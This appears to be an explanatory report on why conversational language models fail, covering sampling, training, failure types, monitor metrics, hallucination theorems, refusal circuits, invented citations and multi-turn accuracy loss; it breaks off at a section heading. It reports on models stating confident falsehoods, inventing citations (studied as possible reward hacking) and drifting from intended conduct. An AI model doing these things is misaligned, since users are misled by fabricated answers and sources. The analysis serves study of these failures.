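# Predicting and explaining failures in conversational language models

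## What is a conversational language model, and what counts as a failure?

A conversational language model, or chatbot, is a computer program that answers messages in ordinary language. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are familiar examples. Each is built on a large language model, a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers (its weights) that developers train mainly to predict what comes next in a piece of text. People use chatbots to look things up, draft letters, fix code and talk through their troubles, and much of the time the replies are good. Some replies are wrong, miss the point, or stop making sense after an hour of sensible conversation. Bad replies can be as fluent as good ones, so it is hard to tell them apart by style. Why replies go wrong, and whether anyone can predict it, depends largely on how the chatbot produces them.

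### How a reply comes about

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, each one a candidate to come next. After "The capital of Australia is", a model might put 0.80 on "Canberra" and 0.15 on "Sydney" and spread the remaining 0.05 thinly over everything else (the numbers are invented). Software then picks one token, attaches it to the end of the text, and runs the network again on a text that is now one token longer. This goes on until the pick is a special token that marks the end of the reply. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product, with one factor for each token given all the tokens before it:

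P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The software could always pick the most probable token. More commonly it samples, drawing a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so about 15 replies in 100 would name Sydney. A setting called the temperature, T, makes the probabilities more or less even. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. At T = 0.5, Canberra's share rises to about 0.97 and Sydney's falls to about 0.03. Because of sampling, an unchanged model can give both right and wrong answers to the same question.

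The model also cannot delete a token once it has been added to the reply. Each step takes in all the earlier tokens, including any that made the reply worse. Once the reply has named Sydney as the capital of Australia, the network computes probabilities for the continuation of a text in which Sydney is the capital. Later tokens can still correct the error, and sometimes do.

Conversations work the same way. The network's weights do not change between messages. Before each reply, software joins the whole exchange so far into one sequence, with special markers that show whether a passage comes from the user, the assistant, or the system prompt (standing instructions that the user normally does not see). The sequence ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the network continues from there. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on how developers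 turn language models into assistants, gives the example of a chatbot whose system prompt asks for the style of a pirate. A user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting, the chatbot answers six, and the user asks whether it is sure. To produce its next reply, the model receives the system prompt, both of the user's questions, and its own earlier answer as input.

### Two stages of training

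In pretraining, the first stage, the network predicts each next token in an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the token that actually came next becomes a little more probable. Most companies don't publish the details, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives them for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI and partner universities. These models were trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, then 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen skills such as mathematics and coding, then another 50 or 100 billion to accustom them to long documents. For the larger of the two model sizes, these three stages took about 47 days on a cluster of up to 1,024 processors, and everything afterwards took about nine days.

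Pretraining produces a base model, which makes a poor chatbot. Asked for the capital of France, it may well continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", because lists of questions are a common kind of text. Lambert prompts a large base model, Llama 3.1 405B, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an act on internet gambling and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, which went through further training, answers the same prompt in two sentences and stops.

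That further training is post-training, and it usually combines several methods. In instruction tuning, the model goes on predicting tokens, but the text now consists of example conversations and only the assistant's side counts. Preference tuning works on whole replies. A judge compares two replies to the same request, and training shifts the model towards the sort of reply that judges favour. In the classic version, a second network (the reward model) learns to give each reply a score r, such that the probability of a judge preferring reply A to reply B is

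σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

If reply A scores one point higher than reply B, the judge picks A about 73% of the time. Reinforcement learning, which trains the model by trial and reward, then makes high-scoring replies more likely. For tasks such as mathematics and programming, developers can often replace the judge with a program that checks the answer.

The judges were people at first, but increasingly they are other language models, sometimes given a checklist for each request. As a rule of thumb, Lambert says that human judgments are noisy but have little bias, while model judgments are consistent but have biases that then appear systematically in the trained model. Either way, the score is "at best a proxy objective" for what the developers wanted. Pretraining has a similar gap, because it rewards matching the text whether or not the text is true.

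Many recent systems are also reasoning models, which write out a long stretch of reasoning before they answer. The "Think" versions of Olmo 3 do this, unlike the "Instruct" versions. The model generates this reasoning token by token, just as it generates the answer, so the reasoning can also go wrong.

### Failure, by what standard?

A failure is a reply, or a whole conversation, that falls short of a stated standard. When a chatbot declines a request, for example, it fails to meet the user's goal but may be doing what the developer intended. Similarly, the pirate accent that succeeds in Lambert's example would be a failure on a tax helpline. The most important standards in practice are truth, the user's goal, and the developer's intended behavior.

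Developers have begun to write down how they intend their models to behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a public document that sets out how the company wants its models to follow instructions, settle conflicts between them and behave safely. The document itself, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), acknowledges that the models in use do not yet fully reflect it. Anthropic has a similar document, a constitution that shapes the training of its model Claude, and *Claude's new constitution* acknowledges that outputs "might not always adhere to the constitution's ideals". Such documents let outsiders compare what a model does with what its developer intended. Lambert points out that it is mostly unknown how hard a company works to make its models follow its document.

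Most failures in ordinary use fall into five kinds, and a single bad reply can belong to more than one.

The best-known failure is the false statement. For example, a user asks who designed the town's railway station, and the model names an architect who never worked there. Researchers call such a statement a hallucination when it is plausible and expressed without any doubt. Some of them dislike the term because it likens a program to a mind that perceives things.

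A response can fail because the chatbot misread the request, even if everything in it is true. For example, a user pastes in a letter and writes "make the ending shorter", and the chatbot cuts the whole letter to half its length.

Some failures appear only after several turns, where a turn is one message from either side. One such failure is a loss of accuracy over turns. For example, a user planning a trip mentions a budget, then the dates, then a child who gets carsick, and the itinerary in the model's sixth reply ignores the budget. The same model might have met all the requirements if the user had put them in one message.

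A change of conduct is a failure in which the assistant stops behaving as its developer intended, even if what it says is accurate. For example, a homework tutor that began by giving hints might be writing the pupil's essays forty messages later. Such a change is called persona drift when the assistant moves away from the character that post-training was supposed to instil. Playing a pirate because the system prompt asks for one does not count as persona drift.

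*DharmaOCR* (2026) describes degenerate text, one of the five failures, as a tendency towards repetitive or generic sequences, in which the model gets stuck in loops of highly probable text. Each repetition makes the next one more probable. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) gives an example in which the model keeps repeating the sentence "The cemetery is designed to be a peaceful place". After a few repetitions, the model's probability for each next word of the sentence levels off near certainty, and it becomes very unlikely to escape the loop. *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them* (2025) uses the term more broadly, to include incoherent output, and notes that degenerate text can have surprisingly low perplexity. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to the model, so a low value means that the model assigns the text a fairly high probability. Loops became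 less common as models grew and instruction data improved, but according to *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025), they have returned with reasoning models, whose training examples contain a lot of backtracking and rechecking.

### Explaining, predicting and detecting

Suppose a chatbot gives the wrong birth year for one in five minor painters. One possible explanation is that the training text hardly mentions these painters, so the network has little information to separate the right year from other plausible ones. If this is correct, it explains the error rate, and developers can use it to identify the kind of question to worry about, but not which painters the chatbot will get wrong.

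Prediction means estimating how likely a particular reply is to be wrong before the model gives it. For example, when a user asks about a painter, a predictor estimates the probability that the model will give a wrong year. Detection happens after the model has replied, when a person or a program finds that the year is wrong.

People often use "predict" for detecting, predicting and explaining failures alike. This causes confusion, because success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others. An editor with an encyclopedia can detect wrong dates without knowing why they occur. A predictor may rely on a regularity that nobody understands. Even a complete explanation may not settle whether a particular answer will be wrong. If sampling gives a question a 20% chance of a wrong answer, no method that sees only the question can do better than estimating that 20% chance.

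Prediction differs from detection in that the alarm comes before the onset, the token or turn at which the failure begins. Such an alarm is an early warning. The onset of a wrong birth year is easy to identify as the first wrong digit. For the tutor that ends up writing essays, two careful readers may well choose different turns. Researchers studying "dialogue breakdown" in the simpler dialogue systems that came before large language models also had to decide at which turn a conversation had gone wrong. When a model misreads a request, its reply may be wrong from the first word. If so, a method that uses only the reply's words cannot give an early warning.

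### The measures, with one worked example

A method that warns of failures can use the words of the conversation, the probabilities of the tokens, or the activations, which are the numbers that the network computes internally, layer by layer, while it processes a token. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from the activations, such as whether the answer will be wrong. In its simplest form, it multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results, and converts the sum to a value between 0 and 1 with the same function σ that turned reward scores into preferences. Reward models commonly have a similar small part on top, but training a probe leaves the underlying network unchanged. A monitor combines any such score with a threshold and raises an alarm when the score crosses it.

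Suppose a monitor estimates each reply's chance of failure as either 0.8 or 0.2, with an alarm threshold of 0.5. Its designers test it on ten replies, five of which are failures. They then use it on a thousand everyday replies, only fifty of which are failures. Assume that failures and sound replies each receive the two scores in the same proportions as in the test.

| Score | Test: failures | Test: sound | Everyday use: failures | Everyday use: sound |
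|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (alarm) | 4 | 1 | 40 | 190 |
| 0.2 (no alarm) | 1 | 4 | 10 | 760 |

In the test, the monitor catches four of the five failures. It also raises an alarm on one of the five sound replies, so its false-alarm rate is 20%. Its calibration, the agreement between stated and actual frequency, is perfect, since 80% of the replies with a score of 0.8 failed and 20% of those with a score of 0.2 did.

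AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the scores rank failures above sound replies. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failure has a higher score than a randomly chosen sound reply, with ties counting half. The test has five failures and five sound replies, which form 25 pairs. The failure scores higher in 16 pairs, ties in 8, and scores lower in 1, so the AUROC is (16 + 4) / 25 = 0.80. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

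In everyday use, the AUROC is still 0.80 and the false-alarm rate is still 20%, but only 40 of the 230 alarms, about 17%, correspond to real failures. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound replies that trigger an alarm, whereas the share of alarms that are false is 83% here and grows as failures become rarer. The scores are also no longer calibrated, since a score of 0.8 now goes with a 17% chance of failure and a score of 0.2 with about 1.3%. The designers could fix this by relabelling the two scores 0.17 and 0.013, which would not change the AUROC because the replies would stay in the same order.

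A monitor that instead gave every reply a score of 0.05 would be perfectly calibrated, because 50 of the 1,000 replies do fail. But every failed reply would tie with every successful one, so the monitor's AUROC would be 0.5 and it could not identify which replies are bad. An explanation that gives the correct overall failure rate but no information about individual cases has the same limitation.

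A false-alarm rate also needs a unit, such as per turn or per conversation. If a monitor checks a conversation after every turn and wrongly flags 2% of sound turns, its chance of raising at least one false alarm over twenty sound turns is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%, if the errors are independent. None of these figures measures timing. Two monitors can both have an AUROC of 0.80 even if one raises its alarms three turns before the onset and the other three turns after.

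## Why do language models state falsehoods with confidence?

In May 2025, researchers asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of one of them, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in the autumn. When the researchers asked three popular chatbots for the title of his dissertation, each gave a different wrong title.

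*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes confident falsehoods to pretraining and to the tests developers use to compare finished models. Pretraining leads to these errors even if the training text contains no mistakes, and the tests then score a model higher for guessing than for admitting it doesn't know. The paper proves the claim about pretraining as a theorem, but the claim about tests rests on a short calculation and a judgment about how developers behave.

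### From writing text to judging it

The theorem links writing valid text to recognising it. If nobody could tell a right birthday from a wrong one using the training text, a model trained on that text will sometimes write wrong birthdays, and the theorem gives a minimum rate for these errors.

Plausible texts of a given kind, such as sentences that give a person's birthday, can be split into valid texts V and errors E. The error rate, err, is the probability that the model generates a text from E. The training text is assumed to contain only valid texts. This assumption favors the model, since real training text contains many mistakes, which would be expected to raise the error rate further.

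In the recognition task, which Kalai and colleagues call Is-It-Valid, a coin flip decides whether a text comes from the training distribution or is a random pick from E, and a classifier has to say which. Any language model can serve as the classifier, because it assigns a probability to every text. The verdict is "valid" if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If err_IIV is the share of wrong verdicts, then

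err ≥ 2 × err_IIV − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. A question about one person's birthday has two valid replies (the right date and "I don't know") and 364 wrong dates, so the ratio is about 0.005. The last term, δ, is the difference between how often the training text is above the threshold and how often the model's own output is.

Suppose the classifier accepts a fraction a of the errors and rejects a fraction b of the training text. Each accepted error has a probability above 1/|E|, so the model generates accepted errors with a total probability of at least a. The fraction of the model's own output that falls below the threshold is within δ of b. Valid texts account for at most |V|/|E| of the model's output below the threshold, because there are only |V| valid texts and each one below the threshold has a probability of at most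 1/|E|. This share is small when errors far outnumber valid texts, and the rest of the output below the threshold is error. The model's total error rate is therefore at least a + b − |V|/|E| − δ. Because a coin flip decides whether the classifier sees an error or training text, a + b is twice err_IIV, and the bound becomes 2 err_IIV − |V|/|E| − δ.

The argument now depends on δ being small. δ is a weak measure of miscalibration because it uses only one threshold. Suppose that 90% of the training text lies above the threshold but only 80% of the model's output does. Raising the probabilities of all the above-threshold texts by a common factor, then rescaling all probabilities to sum to one, would make the training text more probable on average. Pretraining adjusts the model to increase this probability, so a network flexible enough to make this change should end up with a small δ. OpenAI's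 published results for GPT-4 are consistent with this. On multiple-choice questions, the base model's probabilities matched its actual accuracy well, and the match was worse after reinforcement learning.

The proof does not depend on the network's design or on its producing one token at a time. The errors also don't have to concern missing facts, since a classifier can fail because it cannot represent the pattern. Trigram models, the standard language models of the 1980s and 1990s, predicted each word from the two before it. "She lost it and was completely out of" should end with "her mind", and the same sentence with "He" should end with "his mind". A trigram model uses only "out of" in both cases, so it makes the same prediction for both. If the two sentences are equally common, it gets at least half of them wrong.

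Kalai and colleagues put miscounted letters in the same category. They asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and it answered two or three. The fact isn't obscure, but the model receives the word as tokens such as D/EEP/SEE/K. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spells the word out letter by letter and gets the correct answer, one. Other errors occur when a model repeats a popular misconception from its training text.

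### Facts that appear only once

No classifier could do well on birthdays, since they follow no pattern. Kalai and colleagues model such arbitrary facts by assuming that the right answer to each question is picked at random from the possible answers, independently of the answers to other questions. A model can get these facts right only if the training text contains them.

How many questions will concern facts that the training text lacks? A method due to Alan Turing gives an estimate. A collector nets 100 butterflies, and 20 of them are the only ones of their species in the net. The chance that the next butterfly belongs to a species not yet in the net is then about 20%. Similarly, the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer, called the singleton rate or sr, estimates the probability that the next question is about someone new. The resulting theorem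 says that, with a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples and |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any of the questions has.

Suppose that the training text contains 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million of them concern a person whose birthday appears nowhere else. The other 80 million include many statements of Einstein's birthday, which models seldom get wrong. The singleton rate is 0.20. Subtracting the second term, 2/364 or about 0.005, and the third, about 0.015, leaves an error rate of at least 18%, less δ. This is the basis for the paper's rule of thumb that a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong if 20% appear only once. The rule is a good approximation only for a large corpus, because with one million statements the third term grows to 0.118 and the guaranteed minimum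 drops below 8%. The bound is also close to the best possible, since Kalai and colleagues prove that, for the larger corpus, some calibrated model has an error rate of at most about 20.1%.

These percentages apply if users ask about each person's birthday in proportion to how often the training text mentions it. Users who ask mostly about film stars will see fewer errors, and genealogists will see more.

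A model that said "I don't know" about everyone missing from its training text would make no errors on these people. But it would poorly match the text it was supposed to imitate, which gives birthdays even for obscure people. About 20% of that text would lie below the threshold and none of the model's output would, so δ would be about 0.20 and the bound would shrink to zero. The theorem therefore allows a model to avoid these errors by giving up calibration, but pretraining pushes against this.

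### Grading that rewards a guess

Post-training doesn't necessarily preserve calibration, and it removes some false statements, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Kalai and colleagues argue that the rest persist because of how the field evaluates models.

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and zero for a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing is better than abstaining however small p is. Over 365 questions about strangers' birthdays, a model that picks dates at random states about 364 falsehoods, but it still scores about one point, while a model that abstains scores zero.

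Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten widely used benchmarks covering science questions, mathematics, programming and instruction following. Nine grade answers strictly as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade each reply on a ten-point scale, but under its rubric "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair reply that contains a hallucination.

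Their remedy is a penalty for wrong answers. Choose a confidence level t, subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, and leave the other scores as they are. The average score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering is better than abstaining when this is above zero. Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. So answering is better only when the chance of being right is above t.

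For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper lists 2, but its formula gives 3, and a penalty of 2 would put the break-even point at two thirds.) An answer with an 80% chance of being right is worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, so the model should give it. At 70%, the average is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the model should abstain. A threshold of 0.9 requires a penalty of 9 points, and a threshold of zero is the same as ordinary grading.

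Some school examinations have long worked like this, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues add two conditions. First, the instructions for each question should state the threshold, because otherwise developers have to choose between a cautious model and a bold one, and no single model can be best. Second, the penalty should be added to the benchmarks that developers already compete on, because they think a new hallucination test would do little while a dozen famous benchmarks still reward guessing.

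The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it explains what chatbots do only if developers train or select their models to do well on these benchmarks, and if this pressure outweighs whatever else they do to discourage guessing. Kalai and colleagues argue for this explanation, but they did not train two models under different grading rules and compare them.

### What "inevitable" means

Several papers call hallucination inevitable, for quite different reasons. One trivial reason is that most language models give every text a nonzero probability, so every false text has some chance of appearing. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) mention this and then ask how often a model that predicts text well should be expected to hallucinate.

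The singleton result developed from Kalai and Vempala's bound, which *Innovation* (2026) restates with its conditions. Facts must be sparse, meaning that few plausible statements are true. They must also be regular, meaning that after training no unseen statement is more likely to be true than any other (a weaker version of the bound allows them to differ by a fixed factor). A calibrated model then hallucinates at a rate close to the missing mass, the total probability of everything that the training text left out. The correction is on the order of Kn/|U|, where n is the size of the corpus, |U| is the number of unseen statements, and K is smaller when facts are sparser. Once n exceeds roughly |U|/K, the correction is so large that the bound guarantees nothing without a further assumption about the probabilities of facts. Kalai and Vempala also left prompts and "I don't know" out of their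 analysis. The 2025 paper includes both, which is a real improvement because a chatbot answers questions and can decline them.

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) instead use the theory of computation. They treat the truth as a function that gives each question its correct answer, treat the language model as another function from questions to answers, and count any disagreement between the two as a hallucination. They then show that no language model can learn every computable function.

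*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) gives a short version of the proof, which uses Cantor's diagonal argument. We can list all the models, including every stage of every model's training, as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and all the possible questions as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. We can then define a truth in which the correct answer to each question sᵢ differs from the answer that model hᵢ gives. Every model is therefore wrong at least once. No amount of training prevents this, because the better-trained model is also on the list.

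Mohsin and colleagues also claim that each model fails infinitely often, but their proof doesn't establish this. At step k, they contradict the model numbered k mod (k + 1), which always equals k, so they contradict each model only once. The proof is easy to repair by going through the models in the order 0, then 0 and 1, then 0, 1 and 2, and so on, so that each comes up infinitely often. Their separate argument from the halting problem is sound. No program can correctly decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If a language model were wrong on only finitely many such cases, adding a table of the right answers to those cases would give a program that decides every case, which is impossible.

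The diagonal argument needs only one question that each model gets wrong, under a ground truth that the proof constructs to produce the error. It doesn't address ordinary facts such as birthdays or estimate how often anyone would ask that question. Suzuki, He and colleagues, in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025), accept that hallucination is inevitable but argue that this cannot explain the trouble people have with chatbots in practice. These claims are compatible because a set of questions can be infinite and still have a total probability close to zero.

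The computability results also don't allow for honest refusals. If the truth function's output is "14 March", the reply "I don't know" counts as a hallucination because it doesn't match. In the halting version, the model has to answer yes or no. If it could abstain, it could run the program for a million steps, then answer "it stops" if the program has stopped and "I don't know" otherwise. It would never be wrong, though its answers would often be unhelpful.

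Kalai and colleagues make the same point with a system that never hallucinates because it looks up answers in a fixed database, does sums with a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. Every system will lack some answers, but they conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for calibrated base models.

*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) argues from the computability theorems that models need outside help, such as document search, because they cannot fully correct themselves. That is probably good advice, but the theorems are a strange reason for it, because a chatbot connected to a fixed database is still a computer program and the theorems apply to it too.

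### Familiar names and a default refusal

If abstention is to prevent confident falsehoods, a model needs some internal signal of when to abstain. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for one with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Many of these directions match something recognisable. Some of those they found respond to whether the model can recall facts about a given athlete or film.

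Changing the activations along these directions altered how often the chat version refused to answer, even though the researchers had trained their autoencoders on the base model. This suggests that post-training adapted an existing signal to a new use. The directions also disrupt attention heads, the parts of the network that normally carry facts about a name to the position where the answer begins.

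*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traces a related circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. The model refuses to answer by default. Features that respond to known entities suppress the refusal, so the model answers a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan but still refuses when asked about Michael Batkin, a name the researchers made up. When they artificially added a signal of familiarity, the model stopped declining and began to hallucinate, according to IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*.

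The same failure can occur without any tampering. A review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives the example of Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. His name may be familiar enough to switch off the refusal even when the model lacks the fact the user wants. This would explain some of the false statements that look most careless. The signal in these experiments tracks how familiar the person is, and a person can appear in thousands of documents while the title of their dissertation appears in only one.

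The signal also doesn't guarantee that what the model has stored is true. *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that Ferrando and colleagues tested their interventions on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, in English only, and describes similar experiments in Arabic. In Arabic, the model sometimes says with high confidence that the Eiffel Tower is in Dubai, and steering works as well on this error as on correct facts.

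These findings bear on the harshest criticism of the incentive account. In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue that hallucination comes from the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all chatbots, and that no change in grading can remove it. A transformer must always produce a next token, so in their view it cannot withhold an answer. They argue that its probabilities reflect how common a pattern is in text and contain no information about what the model knows. Where the training text has little on a subject, the model produces something that sounds right.

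This account of why a base model invents things is close to the singleton theorem, but it is wrong about abstention. A network that must produce tokens can produce the tokens for "I don't know." Ackermann and Emanuilov accept that a model can learn to abstain as a pattern in its training data, but they insist that it has no internal signal for when to do so. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma both have something like this signal. It is crude and responds to familiarity rather than truth, but training can strengthen or weaken its effect on refusals.

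Their own evidence is a system called the Licensing Oracle, which checks each of a model's claims against a structured store of facts and forces the model to abstain when a claim fails. They report that it prevented every false answer and abstained with perfect precision, but this result was almost guaranteed because the filter lets through only claims it has verified. The result shows that checking against a good database works on questions the database covers, but it doesn't rule out other methods.

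### Wrong answers from facts the model can state

The singleton theorem concerns facts that the training text doesn't supply. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested whether models also go wrong when they have the facts. They built 2,925 items from pairs of similar scientists on Wikipedia. For each item, a language model wrote a description that fitted both scientists, followed by a fact that ruled out one of them. The model under test had to choose between the two names without web search. It also answered two separate questions, one about each scientist, to check whether it knew the facts needed for the choice.

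| Model and setting | Errors, names only | Errors, profiles supplied | Names-only errors with both check questions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 23.9% | 0.2% | 60.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high thinking | 6.2% | 0% | 36.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Chat | 37.2% | 3.4% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Reasoner | 10.6% | 0% | 45.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, low thinking | 2.5% | 0% | 78.1% |
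| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, high thinking | 3.2% | 0% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5.2, low thinking | 11.8% | 0% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2, high thinking | 10.3% | 0% | 53.0% |

In most settings, more than half of the errors came on items where the model had answered both check questions correctly (last column). It got both wrong in at most 5.5% of its errors. A correct answer to a check question can be luck, so the true share of errors made with the facts available may be somewhat lower. Putting both scientists' profiles into the prompt removed nearly all the errors, so the models had little trouble comparing the candidates once they were given the facts.

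Hu and colleagues attribute the errors to competing associations. A prompt that mentions relativity makes the model more likely to answer "Einstein", even if the prompt says that the scientist in question did *not* formulate the theory. Their theorem derives this effect from how often such terms appear together in the training text, but only by assuming that the prompt itself does not shift the balance between the two candidate answers, which comes close to assuming the result.

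In all eight settings, errors were less common when the wrong scientist was the better known. For Claude with low thinking, the error rate was 17.4% in those cases and 34.2% otherwise. This is the opposite of what we would expect if models simply preferred famous names. The researchers take it to mean that the errors come from specific links, such as the one between a person and a prize. They could not check this explanation directly because the companies do not release the models' training text.

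They found similar errors in everyday choices. In one example, a person wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, which would leave the car at home. On 500 questions of this type, Gemini made 18 errors, GPT 44, Claude 81 and DeepSeek 182.

This counts against the incentive account less than the paper's title might suggest. The models had to pick one of two options, so there was no reward for guessing over abstaining, and the researchers say their claims don't cover open-ended fabrication or failures to abstain. Gemini also helped to write the scientist questions, which may have inflated its score. But the results do rule out missing facts as a complete explanation. In the terms of the 2025 theorem, many of these errors would belong with the miscounted letters, where the information is available but the model handles it badly.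 A grading rule that rewards abstention would reduce such errors only if the model had some sign that its choice was unreliable.

### Invented citations

In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) asked whether post-training teaches models to cite books, papers and court cases that don't exist. This is the most direct test of the incentive account so far. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what it is meant to measure. Unless someone looks up the sources, an answer with invented ones looks as well supported as an answer with real ones.

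Naboulsi registered the hypotheses and the analysis before querying any model, and wrote 900 questions on American case law, science and medicine. A third of the questions called for well-known sources, a third for real but obscure ones, and a third had no correct source. Twelve openly available models answered every question under four different prompts. They came from three families, each with a base model and three successive stages of post-training, so the same network could be compared across stages. The models gave 43,200 replies containing 40,840 citations. Software checked the citations against databases, and a language model with web search rechecked those the databases had not confirmed.

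On the obscure questions, an estimated 4.8% of replies from base models contained at least one invented citation, compared with 56.7% from models at the final stage of post-training. Asking for at least two citations raised the share from 34.2% to 73.7% for post-trained models but lowered it from 9.0% to 0.8% for base models. Asking for a long answer without mentioning sources raised the share for post-trained models only to about 45%, so length alone does not explain the increase. These figures are corrected for false citations that the databases had wrongly confirmed. Without the correction, the 73.7% becomes 57.2%, but the pattern is the same.

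Base models mostly ignored the request, so their low numbers are not evidence of honesty. Only 5.3% of replies from the base version of OLMo 2 contained a citation, compared with 76% from its final version. Of the three models Naboulsi added later, the base version of Qwen2.5-72B behaved like a post-trained model, going from 47.8% to 71.7% when asked for sources.

The registered prediction that would have most strongly supported reward hacking failed. Naboulsi reasoned that if models had learned to invent sources because training rewarded it, the increase over post-training should be steepest for obscure sources, where the incentive to invent is strongest. It was about as steep for well-known ones. With twelve models, the study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size, so it could have missed a real one. With fifteen models, the chance was 83%, but the estimate moved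 slightly away from the prediction.

The timing of the increase also fits the incentive account poorly. Most of the increase had occurred by the end of instruction tuning, which involves no reward. The odds of an invented citation were about 10 times those of the base model after instruction tuning and about 17 times after preference tuning, and they did not rise further in the final stage. Example conversations in which the assistant always has an answer may be enough to teach a model to supply one.

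Naboulsi also built a simple automatic judge that used only surface features of the citations, such as their number, and had no information about whether they existed. It rated the final version of OLMo 2 higher than the base version in 86% of pairs, but in only 52%, close to chance, when both had the same number of citations, so the judge was rewarding quantity. A real reward model could easily have the same weakness, though the study does not show that any did.

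As Naboulsi acknowledges, a simpler explanation remains. Post-trained models do what users ask, so a model asked for two sources will invent some if it can't look any up. Compliance can also lead models to cite less often. When the prompt said that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation, 32% of replies included any citation, compared with 68% under the neutral prompt.

The absolute rates are uncertain because the checking procedure caught about 78% of the invented citations in a sample that Naboulsi labelled by hand, and about 22% of the citations it flagged as invented were real. No second person checked the labels. All the models were open, with at most 72 billion weights, so the rates may not carry over to larger commercial systems. To separate reward from compliance, someone would have to train models that differ only in whether they were penalized for inventing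 sources, and compare what they do when asked for references.

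## Why does accuracy fall when a request is spread over several turns?

Hu and colleagues found that models made almost no errors once the prompt contained both scientists' profiles. Supplying the facts works less well when the user spreads them over several messages. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) measured the difference by giving models the same tasks all at once and in pieces, in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. According to Microsoft's *Lost in Conversation*, the final version (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) won a best paper award at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

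### One request in five pieces

One of the tasks is a school arithmetic problem. Jay is making snowballs for a fight with his sister. He can make 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he will take to reach 60. Eight melt every hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours.

The researchers split this problem into five pieces, which they call shards. The first is the question of how long it will be before Jay is ready. The others add, one at a time, that he is preparing for a fight with his sister, that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. In every task, the first piece gives the overall goal and the rest make sense in any order. A language model proposed the pieces, and the researchers reviewed every set by hand. They kept a set only if putting all its pieces in one message produced at least 80% of the score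 from the original wording.

In the split conversations, another language model, GPT-4o-mini, plays the user. It has the whole list of pieces and reveals at most one per turn, choosing one that suits the conversation and rewording it slightly. The model under test isn't told that the request will come in pieces. Whenever it offers a full answer, software extracts and grades it. The conversation ends when an answer is right or no pieces remain, and the best answer counts. The model can therefore get several tries in a split conversation, but it gets only one when the request comes in a single message.

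As a control, the researchers also sent all the pieces at once in a bulleted list. If models do as well with the list as with the original wording, the rewording can't be the reason they do worse in the split conversations.

The experiment used about 600 instructions of six kinds: writing Python functions, writing database queries, writing commands for other software, solving arithmetic problems, captioning tables, and summarizing about twenty documents with citations. Fifteen models attempted each version of each instruction ten times, except that two models skipped the summaries because the documents did not fit in their context windows. Most of the other tasks took up fewer than 8,000 tokens, so these conversations were not especially long.

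### How far scores fell

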